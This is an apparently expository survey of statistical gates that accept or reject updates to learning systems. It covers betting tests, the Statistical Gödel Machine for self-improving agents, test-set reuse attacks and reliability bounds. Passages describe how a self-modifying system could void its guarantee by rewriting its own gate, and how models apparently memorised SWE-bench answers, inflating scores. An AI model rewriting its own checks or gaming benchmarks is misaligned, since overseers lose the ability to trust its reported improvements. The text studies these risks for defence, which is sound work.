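The test in the table requires the manufacturer to fix the number of cases in advance and look at the result once. Engineers would rather watch the results come in, stop early if the candidate is clearly better, and continue if it is close. With an ordinary test, doing this raises the chance of wrongly accepting an update above the stated limit, as does extending a zero-failure test after a failure.

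An *anytime-valid test* allows engineers to stop whenever they like. ZayxShawn uses a simple one. The gate runs both versions on the same cases and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. Each remaining case is a win if only the candidate is right and a loss if only the incumbent is. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of $E_0=1$ and bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate each time:

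$$E_i=\begin{cases}E_{i-1}(1+\lambda)&\text{after a win}\\E_{i-1}(1-\lambda)&\text{after a loss.}\end{cases}$$

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of these cases, so the bets are fair at best and the expected wealth never rises. *Ville's inequality* then gives

$$P(E_i\ge1/\alpha\text{ for some }i)\le\alpha.$$

The reason can be seen in a gambler who starts such a game with a wealth of 1, never goes into debt and stops on reaching 20. The gambler's expected final wealth is at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 1 in 20, those successes alone would raise the expectation above 1. The gate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as $E_i$ reaches $1/\alpha$, however often anyone has checked the results.

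With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. A candidate that wins its first eight disagreements reaches 25.6 and passes. If it instead wins twice, loses once and then keeps winning, its wealth goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.25, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53, 3.80, 5.70, 8.54, 12.8, 19.2 and 28.8, so it passes at the eleventh disagreement. If the versions disagree on 2% of cases, eleven disagreements take about 550 cases. At the level of 0.0005 from the equal division, the threshold is 2,000, and a candidate needs 19 wins in a row instead of eight.

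The choice of $\lambda$ affects how quickly good candidates pass, but not the error rate. A candidate that wins 60% of disagreements tends to lose wealth at $\lambda=0.5$, because each loss halves its wealth and each win increases it by only half. At $\lambda=0.2$ its wealth grows by about 2% per disagreement on average, so it needs roughly 150 disagreements to reach 20. The gate can also divide its starting wealth among several values of $\lambda$ and use the total, but it can't run several bets separately and pick the most successful one afterwards.

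Counting how often the old and new versions disagree can be enough to accept an update, without judging which version was right. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that an update can't lower the score on a case where both versions respond in the same way. If the two controllers respond differently to fewer than 1% of fluctuations, the update can't have lowered the score by more than one point, and no expert has to judge any of the responses. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of the tests of harmless updates ended this way. When experts did have to label cases, the method needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample. Even if every verdict is correct, a tolerance of one point per update can still let the score fall by ten points over ten updates.

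ZayxShawn tried the betting gate on small language models that revised their own instructions for solving math problems. When the proposed changes included one real improvement, the keep-if-higher rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of them didn't improve accuracy on a separate set of problems. The betting gate accepted only the real improvement in all five runs. But it tests each candidate at the 5% level, so it limits the chance of wrongly accepting any one candidate, not the chance of doing so at least once in a run. ZayxShawn considered it unnecessary to correct for testing many candidates and reported that one method of doing so sometimes missed the real improvement.

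### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The *Statistical Gödel Machine* of Wu and colleagues, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, combines testing by betting with an error budget for the whole sequence of updates. It is named after Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* of 2003, a program that changes itself only after it has formally proved that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data, so the *Statistical Gödel Machine* instead uses a statistical test of whether the updated system is better than the current one.

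A closer forerunner is *high-confidence policy improvement*, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015 for systems that learn by trial and error. Their method calculates a lower confidence bound on how well a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would perform, based on records of what happened under earlier policies. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the method as a test of whether the new policy meets a specified performance requirement. The 2015 method already covered repeated updates, but a confidence level for each update doesn't by itself limit the total error over all of them.

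The Statistical Gödel Machine's theorem makes that step explicit. Let $H_k$ be the event that candidate $k$ is no better than its incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that the gate accepts it. Let $\mathcal{G}_k$ stand for everything known before the test, including both versions and the level $\alpha_k$. The theorem has two conditions. Whenever the candidate is no better, its chance of acceptance given $\mathcal{G}_k$ must be at most $\alpha_k$, and the levels must never add up to more than $\delta$. Then

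$$P(\text{the gate ever accepts a candidate that is no better})\le\delta.$$

The proof is short. For a single attempt,

$$P(H_k\cap A_k)=E\big[\mathbf{1}_{H_k}P(A_k\mid\mathcal{G}_k)\big]\le E[\mathbf{1}_{H_k}\alpha_k]\le E[\alpha_k],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{H_k}$ equals 1 if the candidate is no better and 0 otherwise. By the union bound, the probability of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of these expectations, which is at most $\delta$.

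The attempts don't have to be independent, because the limit for each one holds given all earlier results. Whoever proposes the candidates can therefore study those results. If the score keeps the same meaning and nothing else changes the system, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every accepted update raises the true score. Small losses can't accumulate in that case, because the gate has no margin that would let a slightly worse update through.

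The protocol follows from these conditions. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data. The gate then freezes one candidate, the incumbent, the score and the test, reserves $\alpha_k$, and compares the two versions on new evidence, usually fresh test cases. If the candidate passes, the system must install the exact version the gate tested. A candidate may not alter the gate, the test data or the record of the budget, so the guarantee doesn't cover a system that rewrites its own gate.

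### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first tested the gate on a small numerical problem with known answers. A program estimated 36 integrals, and each update changed the number of intervals it used. The score was the share of integrals it estimated accurately enough. They ran each gate 2,000 times, with 40 rounds per run. The screening-only gate accepted a candidate if it did better on eight sampled comparisons. The other two testing gates used this screening as a first stage and then ran a longer betting test.

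| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each candidate | none | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | none | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | none | 47.2% | 0 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine prevented the false acceptances and reached a final score about two points higher, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons. The separate 5% tests did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons, so the experiment supports proper testing but shows no benefit from the shared budget. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, even screening alone made no false acceptances, and the extra comparisons did not help.

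The budget did reduce false acceptances in artificial sequences where 30% of candidates had no effect. Between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs with separate 5% tests contained a false acceptance, compared with at most 0.2% under the Statistical Gödel Machine. Nearly all the extra false acceptances were of updates with no effect, and harmful updates were accepted in at most one run in 2,000. The budget also blocked good updates. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted 0.32 good updates per run, compared with 1.30 for the separate tests.

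With 40 useless candidates, separate 5% tests could in theory produce a false acceptance in 87% of runs. The observed rate was far lower, partly because screening removed most of the useless candidates. On average, fewer than four candidates with no effect reached the main test per run, and the betting test passed only about 1% of those. The theoretical worst case is still the relevant number if nobody knows how many useless candidates to expect.

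The gate misses good updates because the test's level shrinks with each attempt. A candidate with a gain of 0.10 does better than the incumbent in 55% of these artificial comparisons and worse in 45%. With at most 512 comparisons, the betting test has a 28.7% chance of accepting it at the 5% level. By the tenth attempt, when the level is $0.05/110$, that chance is 4.6%. Even the best test limited to 512 comparisons could not exceed 14.6% at that level. By the earlier formula, about 3,700 comparisons would be enough for a 90% chance. If the limit on comparisons never rises, the gate will eventually stop accepting updates altogether.

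Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on a neural network that sorts photographs from ImageNet-100 into 100 categories. In each of two rounds, they trained three copies of the incumbent network at different learning rates and chose the one that did best on development data. The gate then compared this candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 randomly drawn photographs. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 photographs and only the incumbent on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. In the second round, the candidate scored 0.4 points higher than the incumbent on the development data, but only the candidate was right on 401 of the drawn photographs and only the incumbent on 405, so the gate rejected the candidate.

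The first update raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4% on photographs kept aside for a final check, and the rejected candidate would have added only 0.04 points. Each confirmation took about half a minute, while training the three copies took 70 minutes, so the gate added very little time here. This shows that the procedure works in practice, but two attempts are too few to estimate how often it would make mistakes. A separate 5% test would also have rejected the second candidate.

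### Limiting the share of bad updates

Some developers would accept an occasional bad update in exchange for faster progress. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared several gates on AI agents that revised their own instructions, memory and workflow over 30 rounds. The comparison covered two language models and three sets of tasks, with five runs for each combination. One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate accepted no updates, and another accepted only three across all its runs.

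The agents had only 200 validation examples, which probably explains much of this. With that many examples, Wu and colleagues' simplest bound requires a candidate tested at a level of 0.025 to appear more than 19 points better to pass. On the tenth attempt with a 5% budget, it must appear 28 points better.

Gao and colleagues proposed a gate called TRUST that limits the expected *share* of accepted updates that are bad. After each acceptance, it can use a less strict significance level for the next test, much as BABR earns alpha-wealth from new benchmarks. On average, TRUST raised scores by 24.8 points, compared with 22.4 for ZayxShawn's gate and 23.6 for keep-if-higher. These differences are small for five runs per setting. The share of accepted updates that failed to improve the score differed much more, at 2.8% under TRUST and 45.6% under keep-if-higher.

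TRUST's formal guarantee is far weaker than these results. It allows an expected 30% of accepted updates to lose ten points or more, and it doesn't count an update that loses nine points as bad. Limiting the share of bad updates is also unsuitable where a single one could do permanent damage, because good updates don't compensate for it. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) kept the Statistical Gödel Machine's stricter target for a larger agent system, reasoning that an accepted change is irreversible, but left this gate out of his main programming experiments because it took too long to run.

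### Why a better average can hide a worse disaster

All these comparisons use an average score. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the controller's test cases is a dangerous surge and the rest are harmless fluctuations. The incumbent handles 90% of the harmless fluctuations correctly and never misses a dangerous surge. The retrained candidate handles 91% of the harmless fluctuations correctly but misses half of the dangerous surges. The overall score rises from 90.01% to 90.96%. A superiority test with enough cases will accept the candidate, and under the theorem, this is not a false acceptance because the average has improved.

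The manufacturer could give a missed surge a thousand times the weight of an unwanted shutdown. The candidate would then fail, but it would become very hard to confirm that an update causes fewer unwanted shutdowns. Because the score has to stay within fixed bounds, the same improvement on harmless fluctuations would raise it by only a thousandth as much, and the earlier formula would require a million times as many cases. Tests that account for the score's small variation need fewer cases, but they still need enough dangerous surges to rule out a rare failure.

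A separate zero-failure test for dangerous surges avoids this problem. If the manufacturer divides a 5% total risk of wrongly accepting a candidate equally among 100 attempts, each candidate must handle about 76,000 test demands without a miss to meet the limit of one miss in 10,000. A single test at the full 5% would require 30,000.

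## Keeping the test evidence valid from one update to the next

A gate that needs 76,000 new test demands for each candidate would use 7.6 million over 100 attempts. Running every candidate on the same test set would require far fewer, but the error limits in the previous section assume that nobody used earlier candidates' results on those test cases to design the current one. Engineers keep the changes that scored well and drop the rest, so after a few rounds the candidates depend on the particular cases in the set.

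### How a test set wears out

Suppose engineers try 100 changes to the furnace controller. Each changes which harmless fluctuations the controller gets wrong, but none changes its true score of 90%. On a fixed set of 1,000 recorded fluctuations, the scores scatter around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.95 points. The best of the 100 scores about 92.4% on average, but it would still average 90% on new fluctuations.

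If the engineers had fixed all 100 candidates in advance, the union bound would correct for this. The problem is worse when they use each result to design the next candidate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions, where participants submit predicted labels for a test set and the host publishes their scores. The attacker submits random labels, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 52.3%, but the vote would score about 57%. On any other data, the vote would still have an expected accuracy of 50%. Its false gain on the test set grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ labels.

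Reusing test data can make its results misleading, even without any bad intent. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and a *holdout set* (test data kept apart from training) of the same size. All 10,000 attributes were random noise and the labels were coin flips. The analyst picked 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from them. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, though no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. The error came from using the holdout set to check which attributes held up, a step that looks like good practice.

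### Fresh data for every attempt

The safest remedy is to freeze the candidate before collecting new test cases, as in Wu and colleagues' protocol. Each data set then supports only one decision. At the 14,600 cases per attempt calculated earlier, 100 attempts require 1.46 million cases.

Engineers can still train the next candidate on used test cases. A manufacturer whose plants record every fluctuation automatically may be able to afford new test cases for each update, but a hospital that needs experts to label every case probably can't.

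### Revealing only whether a candidate passed

A test data set can be reused for more updates if developers learn less from it. Suppose they learn only whether the gate accepted each candidate. The first candidate doesn't depend on any result. The second can take two forms, one for each possible answer, and the third can take four. Over $T$ attempts there are $2^T-1$ possible candidates, although the developers build only $T$ of them. In principle, someone could have listed them all before the first test, so the union bound applies to the whole list. Testing each candidate at a level of $\delta/(2^T-1)$ keeps the chance of any false acceptance below $\delta$.

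For 100 attempts the list has about $10^{30}$ entries, but the number of test cases depends on the logarithm of the level, so each further attempt adds only 600 to 700 cases. By the earlier formula, one set of about 80,300 cases supports all 100 decisions. If the manufacturer retires the set after the fifth acceptance, far fewer sequences of answers are possible, so 30,000 cases are enough. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting in a method called SparseValidate, which limits how many times the less common answer can occur.

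*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) develops less wasteful versions for medical software. The first improvement recycles the error budget. With three attempts and a 5% budget, each of the seven possible candidates starts at a level of 0.0071. If the gate accepts the first candidate, 80% of its share can pass to the next one, raising the next candidate's level to 0.0129. This is safe because the budget limits only the chance of *at least one* false acceptance. If the first acceptance was correct, it caused no error, and if it was false, later false acceptances can't make that chance any higher.

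The second improvement uses the fact that successive versions usually make many of the same mistakes. Their scores on one test set therefore rise and fall together, which makes the union bound stricter than necessary. In the most powerful method, the developers also write down in advance the updates they would make if they ignored the test results. The gate runs these planned updates on the test set without revealing the results. The closer the real candidates stay to the plan, the less strict their tests need to be.

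Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer who tried to exploit the test set. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were unacceptable. Testing each change separately at the 10% level on the same 100 observations led to at least one approval in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The corrected methods all kept the chance of a bad approval to 10%.

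In a second simulation, most changes were beneficial and the developer could make 15 attempts on 800 observations. Dividing the budget equally over the whole list led to two approved changes on average, recycling led to 4.5, and the method with planned updates led to 5.5. The ranking was the same for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, tested on 500 admissions, but the differences were smaller.

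All of these results require that engineers learn only whether each candidate passed or failed. If they look up which fluctuations a rejected candidate got wrong, a test can lead to more than two possible next candidates. They therefore need separate data for finding and repairing faults.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Developers usually want to see a score. Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* publishes a new one only when a submission beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. With a margin of two percentage points, the best score can improve only about 50 times, so most submissions reveal almost nothing. With high probability, the published best score differs from the true one by at most a constant times $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of test examples.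 The number of submissions matters little because $k$ appears only inside the logarithm, but halving the bound takes roughly eight times as much test data.

The guarantee covers the published score. It doesn't show that each step up was a real improvement, because the allowed error is larger than the margin. It also assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If ten teams in one company each used their own Ladder on the same data and shared what they learned, they would presumably need about ten times as much data.

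*Thresholdout*, the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, can answer many more kinds of question. Developers use the training data freely but can reach the holdout set only through a program. When they ask for a candidate's accuracy, the program calculates it on both sets. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, the program returns the training figure, so the developers learn only that the two roughly agree. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering once it has returned $B$ of these noisy holdout figures.

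With high probability, every answer from Thresholdout is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until developers have overfitted the training data $B$ times. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout avoided the false 63% accuracy, though its answers could still be wrong by up to four percentage points. However, Dwork and colleagues ran it with less noise than their proof requires.

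The table shows how much data the proofs require for a total error probability of 5%. The first three rows are for a gate that should detect a five-point gain. The last two are for scores that should be within five points of the truth.

| Method | Test cases for 100 candidates | Test cases for 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data for each candidate | 1.46 million | 17.4 million |
| One set, pass or fail only | 80,300 | 623,000 |
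| One set, pass or fail only, retired after five acceptances | 30,000 | 42,000 |
| Ladder | about 280,000 | about 350,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of ten | about 55 million | about 69 million |

These are worst-case numbers, and ordinary developers may overfit to the test set far less. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the ranking of a real competition, which had 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams and public scores based on 3,600 labels. The competition had seen little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original. They suggest that people who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. An automated search that makes thousands of attempts and uses every decimal place of the score is closer to their attack.

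### A fixed pool of cases and future use

Fresh random draws can come from a pool of cases that developers have used before. Wu and colleagues show that if the gate freezes the candidate and then draws at random from a fixed pool, the test is valid for the candidate's accuracy on that pool, even if some items appeared in earlier tests. The test doesn't support claims about cases outside the pool.

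Suppose the manufacturer of the controller that scored 92.4% on 1,000 recorded fluctuations draws 25,000 test cases from those recordings, with repeats. The controller will again score close to 92.4%, with a margin of about 0.3 points. It will still score 90% in the plants, because drawing more cases only gives a more precise estimate of its score on the 1,000 recordings.

Wu and colleagues' test on ImageNet-100 used 25,000 photographs drawn in this way. The evidence that the accepted update also helps on other photographs comes from a separate set they kept for a final check. To make a claim about future use, the manufacturer needs either cases not used in development or one of the methods above, with $n$ set to the number of distinct cases in the pool.

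### Test items that models had already seen

Developers can't control what they reveal if the test items are already public. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, has 500 problems taken from bug reports for 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code and must write a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 problems from an earlier version. Three engineers reviewed each problem.

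OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't specify.

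The audit covered problems that models tended to fail, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. That percentage amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If none of these could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the best published score of 80.9%.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had been trained on the problems. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns for each problem, changing its approach between turns. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem's wording. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't, and correctly connected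 it with a later release of the software.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score over the previous six months. The audit doesn't show how many of them the model solved from memory, or how much the scores of other models were inflated. But a gate that used this benchmark could accept an update because the new version had memorized more of the answers. Neither the Ladder nor a pass-or-fail gate would prevent this, since both assume that the first candidate doesn't depend on the test set. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

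### When the demands change over time

Even a secret test set goes out of date. If the plants switch to a new fuel, last year's fluctuations no longer match the plants' operational profile. An update that was better last year than the version it replaced may now be worse, and even an unchanged version can get worse.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a method for medical software that receives a new batch of correctly labelled data in each period. The method runs several approval policies side by side, some quick to approve updates and others cautious, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. After each period, it multiplies each policy's weight by $e^{-\lambda\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the policy's average loss and $\lambda$ sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights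 so that they add up to 1. If two policies start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in every period, and $\lambda$ is 1.6, the worse one has about 4% of the weight after ten periods.

The software can also decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss $\delta$. The furnace controller, for example, could stop the furnace and call an operator. The method assumes that no model's expected loss rises by more than a known amount $V$ from its average over recent periods. Under this assumption, developers can choose the settings so that the expected loss, averaged over all periods, is at most $\delta+\varepsilon$ for a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. This bound holds even if developers design updates in response to earlier results and the shifts depend on earlier approvals.

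In Feng's four simulations, the best fixed policy depended on how the data changed. Repeated significance tests worked well when the data were stable but badly when the data shifted after each approval. The learning method, with 12 policies to choose from, did at least as well as the best fixed policy in all four. Feng also tested the learning method on real data. On intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019, an unchanged model's loss in predicting hospital deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, and the learning method gave about 0.08. On Yelp reviews, an unchanged model's error in predicting ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated significance tests did best there, and the learning method did almost as well.

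The guarantee is much weaker than these results. In the simulations, $\delta$ equalled the first model's loss and $\varepsilon$ was 60% of $\delta$, so the bound allowed an average loss 60% higher than the first model's. The bound also limits only the average loss, which a single overheated furnace would hardly change. And no one can prove from past data that the next shift will be smaller than $V$.

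### When the update itself changes the demands

An update sometimes changes the demands on the system. Suppose a new version of the controller halves the chance of missing a dangerous surge, from 0.00002 to 0.00001. Operators notice fewer unwanted shutdowns and run their furnaces closer to the limit, which triples the number of surges from 100 a month to 300. The expected number of missed surges rises from 0.002 to 0.003 a month, although the new version is better on every test. Tests on old recordings, however many, can't reveal this, because the plants made those recordings while the old version was in control.

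The theory of *performative prediction*, which Perdomo and colleagues published in 2020, describes what happens when a model is retrained repeatedly on data that it has influenced. Suppose engineers reset the controller's predicted pressure each month to last month's average, and operators respond by running at $10+0.5x$, where $x$ is the predicted pressure. Starting from zero, the prediction goes to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and eventually settles at 20. If the coefficient were 1.1 instead of 0.5, the pressure would rise without limit. Sengupta shows more generally that, for losses with suitable curvature, retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

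A system can settle down and still be unsafe, since the furnaces in this example might overheat at 18. A self-improving agent can also influence its own training data and the evaluator that judges it. Sengupta points out that this influence invalidates the proof of the usual guarantees but does not show that they fail, and treats the claim that they still hold as an open conjecture. Feng's bound covers shifts that the software causes if they stay within $V$, so the manufacturer would need evidence about how strongly operators react to an update before relying on it.

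## Adding up the risk: a bound for the whole sequence and its cost

Suppose the furnace controller is now used in enough plants to face 10,000 dangerous surges a month in total. The manufacturer plans 100 monthly updates, so the successive versions will face a million surges in a little over eight years. It wants to promise that the chance of missing even one surge in that time is at most 2%.

The manufacturer can derive such a promise from tests under a few assumptions. The number of attempted updates is finite. The manufacturer freezes each candidate, draws its test demands from the same distribution as the real ones, and notices every failure. For a given version, the outcomes are independent. A candidate that fails even once in its tests never goes into use.

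### A limit on every version

The more obvious derivation sets a limit, $p^*$, on the failure probability of every accepted version. A surge can then get past the controller in two ways. Either the gate has accepted a version that exceeds the limit, which has probability at most $\delta$, or every version meets the limit and one fails anyway, which has probability at most $Mp^*$ over $M$ demands. By the union bound,

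$$P(\text{any failure in use})\le\delta+Mp^*.$$

If each part gets 1%, $p^*$ must be $0.01/1{,}000{,}000$, or one in 100 million. Dividing the other 1% among 100 attempts leaves each with a false acceptance probability of 0.0001. The zero-failure formula then gives

$$n\approx\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{10^{-8}}\approx 921\text{ million}$$

failure-free tests per version. A machine that simulates one surge a second would need 29 years to test a single version. An unequal split helps somewhat. With about 0.17% for false acceptances and the rest for failures within the limit, 600 million tests are enough. As in the theorem that Wu and colleagues proved, the attempts don't have to be independent of one another, so engineers may learn from earlier rejections.

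### Passing the tests and then failing

A bad version does harm only if it passes its tests *and* then fails in use, and the manufacturer can bound the probability of that combination directly. A version with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ tests and then fails within $m$ demands with probability

$$(1-p)^n\left[1-(1-p)^m\right].$$

This is small for a very good version, which hardly ever fails, and also for a very bad one, which hardly ever passes. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-p)^m=n/(n+m)$. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the worst value of $p$ is therefore about $1/n$. A version with that value passes with probability of about $1/e$, or 37%, and then fails with probability of about $m/n$. So for every $p$,

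$$P(\text{pass, then fail})\le\frac{m}{en}.$$

The exact maximum is always a little lower, so the inequality holds for any $n$ and $m$. If each attempt gets $n$ tests and there are $M$ demands in total, summing over all attempts gives a total risk of at most $M/(en)$. To keep this to 2%, the manufacturer needs $1{,}000{,}000/(0.02e)$, or about 18.4 million, tests per version and 1.84 billion in all. About seven machines, each running one surge a second, could keep up with monthly updates.

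The table shows how the two probabilities combine for versions of different quality, each with 18.4 million tests and 10,000 demands in use.

| Failure probability per demand | Chance of passing | Chance of failing in use | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 98% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 0.00000001 | 83% | 0.01% | 0.008% |
| 0.000000054 | 37% | 0.054% | 0.020% |
| 0.0000001 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.016% |
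| 0.000001 | 0.000001% | 1% | practically zero |

Each version adds at most 0.02% to the total risk, so 100 versions add at most 2%. The first derivation needs 50 times as many tests because it treats a version just over the limit as certain to fail in use, when the chance of such a version failing during its month is only one in 10,000. It also treats every version within the limit as exactly at the limit and certain to pass. With 921 million tests per version, the second derivation puts the total risk at 0.04%.

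Without further assumptions, the bound can't be improved much, because the true total is 1.98% if every candidate has a $p$ of about $1/n$.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, did the same maximisation in continuous time for a single fault that engineers remove if it causes a failure in testing. For example, a program with one fault needs up to 3.7 years of earlier use to have a 90% chance of a year without failure. With $N$ faults, the requirement is $N$ times as long, for the same reason that the bound $N/(eT)$ in growth models contains $N$. The bound for the controller has no factor of $N$ because the controller's gate rejects the whole candidate after any failure. If engineers instead repaired only the fault that caused the failure and continued the same test, each remaining fault would contribute its own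 $m/(en)$ to the bound.

The 2% is a forecast made before any tests. It counts the cases where tests keep a bad version out of use, so it is less informative about a version that has already passed. Once in use, the worst version in the table has a 0.054% chance of failing in its month, not 0.02%. A plant owner who wants to know the risk from the present version needs a prior. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a critical system in a fleet of cars that has a 50% prior probability of being free of faults. By their formula, after a year without failure, the chance of a failure in the next year is at most about 17%. Before the first year, the forecast chance of a year without failure followed by a year with one would have been at most 12.5%.

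Good versions can also fail the test. To have a 95% chance of passing 18.4 million tests, a version must have a failure probability below about three in a billion, nearly twenty times lower than the worst case in the table. A manufacturer whose software is good but falls short of this level will spend much of its time testing versions that it then has to reject.

### When a rejected update leaves the incumbent in use

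The sum $M/(en)$ is a valid bound only if the manufacturer fixes each version's exposure before testing it. In the example, an accepted version serves for 10,000 demands. If the next candidate fails its tests, the furnaces have to stop or rely on some other protection for a month. Most manufacturers would keep the current version in use instead, and the bound would then no longer hold.

Suppose the engineers submit candidates that each have a failure probability of 0.00000016 and a 5% chance of passing. After one passes, all their later candidates are so bad that the gate rejects them. The version that passed then serves for the rest of the million demands, instead of its planned 10,000. With 18.4 million tests per candidate, the chance of a failure in use is about 12%, six times the promised total.

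A different argument covers this case. A version with a $p$ above $x/n$ passes with probability at most $e^{-x}$, so over $K$ attempts the chance that any such version gets through is at most $Ke^{-x}$. Since a probability also can't exceed 1, the average of the highest $p$ among all accepted versions is at most

$$\frac1n\int_0^\infty\min(1,Ke^{-x})\,dx=\frac{1+\ln K}{n}.$$

The total risk is then at most $M(1+\ln K)/n$, however the manufacturer divides the million demands among the versions. To keep the total risk within 2% over 100 attempts, each version needs about 280 million tests. This is 15 times the number for fixed exposures but less than a third of the 921 million.

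The manufacturer can reduce the total amount of testing by putting the incumbent through a fresh test after each rejection, before using it for another month. There are then up to two tests a month, each of which could lead to 10,000 demands in use. This doubles the sum, so each test needs 36.8 million demands. The whole programme takes at most 7.4 billion test demands, compared with 28 billion if the incumbent stays in use without retesting.

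### The cost of more frequent updates

The bound $M/(en)$ doesn't depend on the number of updates. If the manufacturer releases ten times as many versions over the same million demands, each version handles a tenth as many demands and can cause a tenth as much harm. The number of tests per version stays the same, so the total number of tests grows in proportion to the number of updates.

| Attempts | Tests per version, exposure fixed | Total, exposure fixed | Tests per version, incumbent stays in use | Tests per version, first derivation |
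|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.4 million | 184 million | 165 million | 691 million |
| 100 | 18.4 million | 1.84 billion | 280 million | 921 million |
| 1,000 | 18.4 million | 18.4 billion | 395 million | 1.15 billion |
| 10,000 | 18.4 million | 184 billion | 511 million | 1.38 billion |

A system that faces few demands needs relatively few tests. The nuclear protection system in Bertolino and Strigini's comparison meets 60 demands in its lifetime, so 1,100 tests per version keep the total risk to 2%. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) report in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that the primary protection system at Sizewell B underwent 5,000 simulated demands. If every version of a system with 60 lifetime demands passed a test of that size, the system's total risk would be at most 0.44%, however many versions there were. To keep the total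 risk to 2%, the airliner type in Bertolino and Strigini's comparison, with 3.6 million flights, would need 66 million tests per version, and the car model, with 3 billion demands, would need 55 billion.

When some versions stay in use much longer than others, giving every version the same number of tests is wasteful. The total is lowest when each version's number of tests is proportional to the square root of its planned exposure. Suppose 99 versions serve for 1,000 demands each and one serves for the remaining 901,000. Giving the short-lived versions 2.4 million tests each and the long-lived one 71 million takes 306 million tests in all, a sixth as many as equal testing would require.

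These figures all depend on a fixed total exposure. If the sequence has no planned end, the terms $m_k/(en_k)$ must still have a finite and small enough sum. With 10,000 demands and 18.4 million tests for every version, the sum reaches 100% after 5,000 updates. Increasing the number of tests in proportion to $k$ isn't enough, because the sum of $1/k$ grows without limit. Increasing it in proportion to $k^{1.1}$ is enough, and keeps the total below 2% if the first version gets 1.9 million tests and the thousandth gets 3.9 billion. If the risk of version $k$ is limited to $0.02/[k(k+1)]$, the thousandth version needs 184 billion tests.

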